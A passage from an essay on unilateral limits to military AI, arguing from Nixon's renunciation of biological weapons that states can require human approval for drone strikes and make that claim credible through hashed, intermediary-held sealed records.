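A government can also limit its own weapons without any agreement. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons because, according to Issues in Science and Technology, he had concluded that they would ultimately make the United States less secure. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Nixon's decision still made sense because the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones to deter an attack.

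Küsters and Conradie object that unilateral limits on military AI would disadvantage only the side that adopts them, and that requiring meaningful human control makes strategic sense only alongside international commitments that states can verify. This is a good argument against giving up a major advantage, but not against limits that also protect the army adopting them. North's limit on automatic fire across the border would protect its own soldiers from being drawn into a fight over a stray drone, even if South did nothing in return.

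A rival learns little about a government's settings from its announcement that it requires human approval, since any government can announce this. Sealed records could make the claim more believable even without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a recording was authentic. A government accused of letting a drone kill civilians could then release the recording and show that it had not changed since the attack. The government would be tempted to release only the recordings that made it look good, so the intermediary should pick some at random for release. These records could matter most in the version of the arms competition where each side would keep human approval if it believed the other would too.
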